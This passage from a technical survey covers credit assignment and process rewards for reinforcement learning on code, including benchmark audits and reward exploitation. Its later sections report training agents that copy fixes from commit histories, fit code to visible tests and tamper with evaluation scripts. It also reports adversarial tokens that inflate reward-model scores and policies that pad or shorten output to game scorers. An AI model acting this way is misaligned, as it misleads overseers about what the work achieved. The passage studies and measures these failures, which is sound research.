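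Each program's own reward is its pass rate. MURPHY then passes rewards back from the repairs to the programs they came from. Under the max rule, a first attempt receives the highest of its own reward and those of its repairs. Under the mean rule, a failed first attempt receives the average of its own reward and its repairs' mean reward. Consider three first attempts:

| First attempt | Own pass rate | Its eight repairs | Reward, max rule | Reward, mean rule |
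|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | all stay at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | one reaches 1, the rest stay at 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | none needed | 1 | 1 |

GRPO compares the first attempts with each other and separately compares the repairs of each failed program. If these three were the whole group, the max rule would give them advantages of −1.41, +0.71 and +0.71, and the mean rule would give −0.05, −1.20 and +1.25.

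The max rule rewards B, which failed most of its tests, as much as C, which was right the first time. The rationale is that a failed program can expose a case the policy had not handled. But B may owe its reward to luck. If each repair has a 10% chance of passing, at least one of eight will pass 57% of the time. The successful repair may also be a complete rewrite that made no use of B. Comparing B's repairs with eight fresh attempts at the problem would show whether B had helped, but MURPHY doesn't do this. Discounting later successes, as VeRPO's outcome reward does, would at least give C a higher reward than B.

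The published results give little sign that this harmed first attempts. The MURPHY team trained three models on 1,000 problems with the max rule. They compared them with a version of GRPO that also gives the policy a second turn but assigns the final result to the whole rollout. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one attempt and with up to three:

| Model | Attempts | HumanEval, GRPO | HumanEval, MURPHY | MBPP, GRPO | MBPP, MURPHY |
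|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 1 | 39.0 | 45.5 | 28.3 | 29.3 |
| | 3 | 41.9 | 52.2 | 33.6 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 70.3 | 79.7 | 46.0 | 44.7 |
| | 3 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 58.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 89.0 | 92.5 | 51.5 | 53.3 |
| | 3 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The largest gain, on HumanEval with OLMo, is partly due to a poor baseline, because GRPO made the model worse than the untrained version, which solved 46.0% with three attempts. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-4B solved 24.3% within five attempts after MURPHY and 19.1% after GRPO.

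The MURPHY paper describes its method and the GRPO baseline as matched in compute. The baseline started 72 first attempts per problem and continued the failures into a second turn, so it generated at least as many programs as MURPHY. But it made only one repair per failure, so the two methods differ in how they sample programs as well as in how they assign credit.

Comparing the max and mean rules comes closer to isolating the effect of credit assignment, since both use the same kind of tree. With OLMo and three attempts, the max rule scored 52.2% on HumanEval, while the mean rule scored 41.9%, no better than GRPO. With Qwen3-1.7B, the two rules differed by only one percentage point. The team's explanation is that averaging dilutes a rare success, which matters most for a weak model.

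MURPHY's advantage may not carry over to repositories. When Li and colleagues ran it on their repair tasks, it scored 35.2% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly below GRPO's 36.4%. The tree also grows quickly, and a third turn could add another 512 programs per problem. Qwen3-1.7B scored 83.9% on HumanEval when trained with three turns, below the 86.6% it scored with two. Updating on only the 40 most informative of 72 programs hardly changed the scores, but it shortened each training step by only 21%, because the system still had to generate and test the whole tree.

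### DiDPO: edits that already recur

A trainer can avoid extra runs altogether by looking for similar steps in the runs it already has. *DiDPO* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for code changes. Its policy works on a programming problem in up to eight steps, each of which may add or delete code. The system samples 32 rollouts per problem.

DiDPO removes comments and blank space from every change, cuts the changes into pieces of different lengths, and looks for similar pieces across rollouts. It compares additions only with additions and deletions only with deletions, because adding a line and deleting it have opposite effects. To decide which pieces to use, it scores each recurring pattern by

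(1 − e^(−L)) · (1 − e^(−(n − 1)))

where L is the average length of the pieces and n is how often the pattern occurs. Very short fragments score low, and a pattern that occurs only once scores 0. DiDPO then picks patterns one at a time, avoiding those that cover the same code.

Within each group of matching pieces, DiDPO bases a piece's local advantage on how its rollout's discounted reward compares with the group's average. It multiplies this advantage by 1.2 and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage, but only for that piece's tokens.

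When the matched pieces of code are identical, this comparison doesn't measure whether one edit is better than another. Suppose the same loop appears in four rollouts and three of them pass. Ignoring discounting and scaling, the loop gets +0.25 in each passing rollout and −0.75 in the failing one, which add up to zero. A different loop with only one pass in four rollouts also totals zero, so the local advantage favours neither loop. The comparison becomes informative when the matched pieces differ slightly. Two loops that are identical except for `>` and `>=` could fall into one group, and the local advantage would then favour the version that passes more often.

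The reported gains are large for a method that added only about 2.3% to training time:

| Model | GRPO, average of five benchmarks | DiDPO | GRPO, average of three competition benchmarks | DiDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 42.8% | 48.4% | 5.7% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 50.6% | 58.6% | 15.2% | 22.1% |

DiDPO's ablations suggest that dividing changes into pieces matters. On APPS, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 31.3% with the full method, 25.0% when DiDPO matched only whole changes, and 23.8% without the local advantage, the same as GRPO. Because DiDPO needs no extra rollouts, this comparison isolates the effect of credit assignment better than MURPHY's does.

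Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so it isn't clear how much of the gain is due to chance. They also give two sizes for the APPS test set, 5,000 problems in the results and 500 in the appendix. Even with 500, the standard error of a single score would be about two points, so the choice of test problems alone would not easily explain the 7.5-point gain.

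## Faulty tests and exploited process scores

SWE-MILE rewards an edit for the failing tests it makes pass, while CRR rewards it based on the result of the finished patch. PSGPO rewards a line if the policy could still write a passing program after it. All three treat the tests as correct, and PSGPO also relies on a trained scorer. In 2026, audits found faults in many tests of this kind, and experiments measured how far a policy can exploit a faulty score.

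### Correct patches that fail

Experts reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench problems to filter out faulty ones and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500, the ones its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 82 of the audited problems (59.4%) had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Because the audit deliberately covered problems that are hard for models, this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of it.

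In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details that weren't in the description. One problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails with an import error. In another 26, the tests were too broad and checked behaviour that the description left out. For one of these, the original change fixed three bugs in a single mathematical function, and the tests check all three although the description covers only one.

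OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the advice after a second audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of them broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and a review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so the true share could be higher.

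An independent audit of the whole set, described on the LessWrong page *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. It counted tasks that were ambiguous or had narrow tests, while OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests let incomplete fixes pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers chose this last fault more often than any other.

### From a faulty test to a faulty step reward

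Both benchmarks measure models, but developers often build training tasks the same way. The Qwen team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a pipeline that takes a change from GitHub and separates the fix from its tests. It keeps the task if the tests fail without the fix and pass with it. This confirms that the tests accept the original fix, but not that they would accept a different correct one.

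If no honest solution can pass a task's tests, a binary reward only wastes rollouts on that task. A reward that ranks failed solutions lets the task affect training, and the effect depends on what is wrong with the tests.

When tests check more than the described bug, a process reward can be fairer than the outcome reward. If the mathematical function has one target test for each of its three bugs, an agent that fixes only the described bug gets an outcome reward of 0. SWE-MILE's test measure would give that correct fix 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.07.

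Narrow tests can make every step look worthless. When the import of `get_annotation` fails, Python can't load the test file, so all its tests fail and the measured progress stays at 0. If CRR replayed the run from just before the correct edit and the replay happened to use the expected name, the edit would get −1. PSGPO could label a correct beginning −1 if none of its 20 completions passed. A PRM trained on such labels could repeat the mistake on tasks whose tests are sound.

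Low-coverage tests cause the opposite problem, because the progress measure reaches its maximum before the work is finished. The agent then has no incentive to continue, and every step that led to the incomplete fix receives credit.

Faulty tasks are also common where denser rewards are supposed to help most. When the Qwen team grouped tasks by how often one of its models solved them, the tasks the model never solved included a much larger share of poor ones. A trainer who adds step rewards to learn from all-fail groups will therefore train more on tasks with unreliable tests. SWE-MILE partly avoids this problem on repair tasks because it discards all-fail groups.

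Filtering the tasks before training seems to help. The Qwen team built a judge that explores each repository, runs commands and decides whether the instructions are clear and match the tests. Measured against human labels, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 91% to 95% for clarity, but only 75% to 81% for the match between instructions and tests. Training on the filtered tasks improved an internal Qwen model's results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but its results on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same.

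### Passing by the wrong route

A sound test can still reward an agent for copying the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Models can also pass tests by drawing on memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, it recalled release notes that mention a parameter the tests require but the task description doesn't.

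The Qwen team reviewed how its agents behaved during training, after removing later commits from the repositories and disabling network access for tasks that didn't need it:

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation scripts | 8.3% | 41.5% |
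| Looking up a fix outside the repository | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Only the last two behaviours were associated with an above-average pass rate. The low pass rate for tampering doesn't prove that tampering is useless, since agents may resort to it on tasks they can't solve.

The team then added its task filter and a monitor that checks each run for such behaviour. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If these are shares of the same set of runs, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so anyone who looked only at test results would have concluded that the safeguards had made the agent worse.

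More precise credit could make copying easier to learn. Suppose an agent finds the original fix in the commit history and copies it. CRR might replay the attempt without that search and, if the agent fails, give the search +1. That credit would be accurate, since the search did cause the pass, but it would reinforce cheating more strongly than GRPO's shared advantage does. Preventing this requires checking the agent's actions as well as its tests.

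### An exact process reward and seven damaged ones

Coding has no perfect step score to compare a faulty one with. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies a different task, in which a program can compute the right score. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. A model must explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the program can find every minimal set of features that forces the decision.

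Suppose the rules block a message because it contains a password and goes to an outside address. An explanation that cites those two features gets an exact score of 1. Another cites them along with six irrelevant ones. Its recall is 1 because it includes both causes, but its precision is 2/8, so its F1 score is 0.4. (The full reward also subtracts points for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.)

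The researchers damaged this reward in seven ways. One version checked only the decision, another only whether the cited features were sufficient to force it, and a third only recall. The other four misread citations at random, merged similar features, used an outdated rule list, or used a language model instead of a program to read the citations.

They also measured each version's selection error before training. This is the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each reward, starting from a true score of 0.731. These are the results on rules not used in training:

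| Training reward | Selection error | Final score under the training reward | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, average of two runs | 0 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Decision only | 0.504 | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.208 | 0.940 | 0.667 |

The model trained with the sufficiency reward scored about 0.20 lower than the one trained with exact scoring, and lower than it had before training. It had learned to pad its explanations, and in one example from late in training it cited eight features when only three determined the decision. With the decision-only reward, nearly every explanation soon had the right decision, so 137 of 150 steps gave no learning signal.

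Some reward errors did little harm to training. When the reward couldn't distinguish between three similar features, two runs ended at 0.844 and 0.806, compared with 0.838 and 0.905 for exact scoring. That reward still ranked explanations almost correctly, with a selection error of only 0.03. The language-model version also did no harm. The ranking seems to matter more for training than the exact scores.

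The sufficiency reward did worse than the exact one in all ten replications, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them, but the size of the loss varied. The exact process reward also beat an outcome reward, which is unsurprising because the experiment measured the quality of the explanation itself. In code reinforcement learning, a process reward has to improve the finished program instead.

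The padding result still applies to some code rewards. SWE-MILE's file measure is also recall-only. It has no penalty for opening irrelevant files, so an agent could get full marks by opening every file. The agents don't seem to have done this, since the measure has little weight and runs got shorter with it.

Arunkumar and colleagues describe verifiers for code as exact, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audits. They also cite Rajan's 2026 finding that 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks accept an incorrect patch. It is unclear whether such false passes do more harm than false failures. In the original experiments, rewards that scored explanations too generously did 2.3 times as much damage for the same selection error, but the replications were too imprecise to confirm the ratio. Mitsuhashi and colleagues, whom they also cite, added random errors to a reward for school mathematics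 and found that false failures did more harm.

### Process reward models in mathematics

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested mathematics PRMs, which score written reasoning without running anything. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems with a PRM's scores as the only reward. The scores rose above 0.9, while accuracy stayed below 4%. The researchers attribute about 43% of the increase in reward to style.

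This is a harsher test than most code methods face, because the policy had no reward for correct answers to discourage it from exploiting the PRM. A model that small would also solve few competition problems with any reward. So the experiment shows that PRM scores can approach their maximum without the policy learning to solve the problems, but it doesn't show that training on those scores destroyed an existing skill.

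The PRMs also had different weaknesses. When the researchers paired a solution with the wrong question, the score from Skywork's PRM usually fell by about 0.8, while the score from Qwen's hardly changed. They also searched for 100 tokens that would raise the score of flawed solutions when added to them. The average score from Skywork's smaller PRM rose from 0.24 to 0.95, and the tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". The search was much less effective against Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM, whose score reached at most 0.35.

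The same attack lowered the Qwen PRM's average score from 0.66 to 0.44. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that this PRM resisted the attack because it scored each solution by its worst step, so improving one step couldn't make up for a bad one elsewhere. Policies trained on the Qwen PRM with reinforcement learning still exploited it by writing very little, which left few steps that could score badly. Those trained on Skywork's PRM wrote elaborate, flawed arguments.

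### Scoring runs without tests

Despite these weaknesses, a learned scorer may be the only option when a task has no tests. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training agents without tests and applies it to AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps.

A judge, GPT-5.4, reads the task and six attempts at it, then writes a rubric, or list of criteria. DRACO keeps only the criteria that at least one attempt failed. An attempt that passes p of the criteria that apply to it and fails f gets

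R = (p − f) / (p + f)

so six passes and two failures earn 0.5. The judge also names the steps behind each verdict. In an attempt with a positive advantage, DRACO gives more credit to steps linked to passed criteria, and in one with a negative advantage, it puts more blame on steps linked to failed ones. As in EGCA, the total stays the same.

The team trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 AppWorld tasks. The scores are the percentage of tasks completed, and the last column is a customer-service benchmark that the team didn't train on:

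| Training reward | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | Banking service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| Pass or fail on tests | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Fixed rubric, one score per attempt | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| DRACO, judged by GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |
| DRACO, self-judged | 81.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |

DRACO beat the test reward by 5.3 points on the normal tasks, or about nine of the 168 tasks, but by only 1.6 points on the challenge set. The test reward isn't a strong baseline, because a binary reward with six attempts per task often gives no signal. GPT-5.4 may also have passed on some of its own knowledge through the rubrics, much as EGCA's debugger might. Without GPT-5.4, the lead on the normal tasks shrank to 1.1 points. Still, these results are good evidence that when no tests exist, an agent can learn from a judge about as well as it would have from tests.

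For repository repair, learned scorers often begin with test results. SWE-RM is a model trained to predict from a finished run whether the patch will pass, without executing anything. SWE-TRACE, another method for software agents, combines a PRM with rubrics. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, compared SWE-RM with their own method, CER, which scores unfinished runs. The task was to pick the best of eight candidates on SWE-bench Verified:

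| Choice among eight | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| SWE-RM | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| CER, after 60 steps | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| Always a passing run, if there is one | 76.2% | 78.6% |

SWE-RM closed only about a fifth of the gap between random and perfect choice. It had learned mainly from runs by a different model, and Yao and colleagues think it adapted poorly to these two models. CER continues its most promising candidates as it goes, so it doesn't choose from the same eight runs. This experiment tested only selection, so it doesn't show how a policy trained on SWE-RM's scores would perform.

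Yao and colleagues used CER for training. GPT-5.6 Sol compared earlier passing and failing runs and wrote a rubric for each task. During reinforcement learning, each new run stopped after 40 steps, and a cheaper model scored it against the rubric. No tests ran at this stage, but the reward was still indirectly execution-grounded because the rubrics came from test results.

Qwen3.5-9B solved 51.6% of test problems after this training, compared with 49.7% when it trained on complete runs and test results. The confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs, so the 1.9-point lead could be chance. CER also used 52.7% fewer tokens at the checkpoint chosen for comparing token use, not counting the earlier runs and the writing of the rubrics. When two runs had different test results, the rubric ranked them in the same order as the tests only 60.9% of the time. A scorer that often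 disagrees with the tests can apparently still be useful for training, perhaps because some disagreements occur when a run does good work and later goes wrong.

### A judge that learns along with the policy

A trainer can also use the policy itself as the judge. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the policy compare pairs of its own failed runs on the same task, with the reference fix as a guide. Their method, BSR, turns these comparisons into a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15, while a passing run still earns 1. BSR doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the cap still limits the bonus or penalty when every run in a group fails.

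Qwen3-14B solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified with BSR and 31.0% without it, after the same number of training steps. Random bonuses of the same size gave 30.9%, so the gain probably came from the comparisons. BSR took about 20% more time, but extending the test-only training by nearly half raised the score to only 32.1%. Scoring each run separately against a fixed list of criteria brought no clear improvement in preliminary trials.

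When the policy is its own judge, the judge changes with every update. Every ten steps, Wu and colleagues checked 200 of its comparisons against those of another model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement, measured by F1, was generally between 0.6 and 0.7 and declined somewhat toward the end of training. The policy kept improving, so the decline did no obvious harm over 400 steps.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure such drift. A trainer keeps a fixed set of responses, has the judge score them again during training, and calculates

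drift = 1 − correlation between the new scores and the original ones

If a judge adds 0.3 to every score, the correlation stays at 1 and the measured drift is 0. This wouldn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group average, but it would mislead anyone who read the rising scores as progress. If the judge starts to score worse responses above better ones, the correlation falls. The survey leaves testing the measure to future work.

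In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), a judge scored 400 patches five times against fixed rubrics, and the scores from different rounds had an average correlation of 0.985. This correlation measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a judge can make the same mistake five times. Despite the high correlation, the ordering of a task's four patches matched exactly across rounds for only 63 of 100 tasks. GRPO learns from differences within a task, so small reversals matter more than the overall correlation suggests.

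### What running the code can settle

An interpreter can determine what a program printed, what value a variable had, or whether an edit made a test pass. Confident wording and padded explanations don't change the results, so execution removes the main weakness of the mathematics PRMs. A PRM trained on execution results is only partly protected, because the policy can still exploit errors in its predictions.

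Running the tests can't show that they require the wrong function name, miss half of the requested feature, or passed because the agent copied the fix. It also gives no credit for a useful step that changes no test result. Rubrics can cover some of these cases, so the Qwen team used them alongside execution for web pages. A judge that read only the source code was prone to favour longer code. The team's alternative judge opened each page in a browser, clicked through it and scored what happened, and was more resistant to this exploit. The browser can show whether a button works, but the model still has to judge whether the page looks right.
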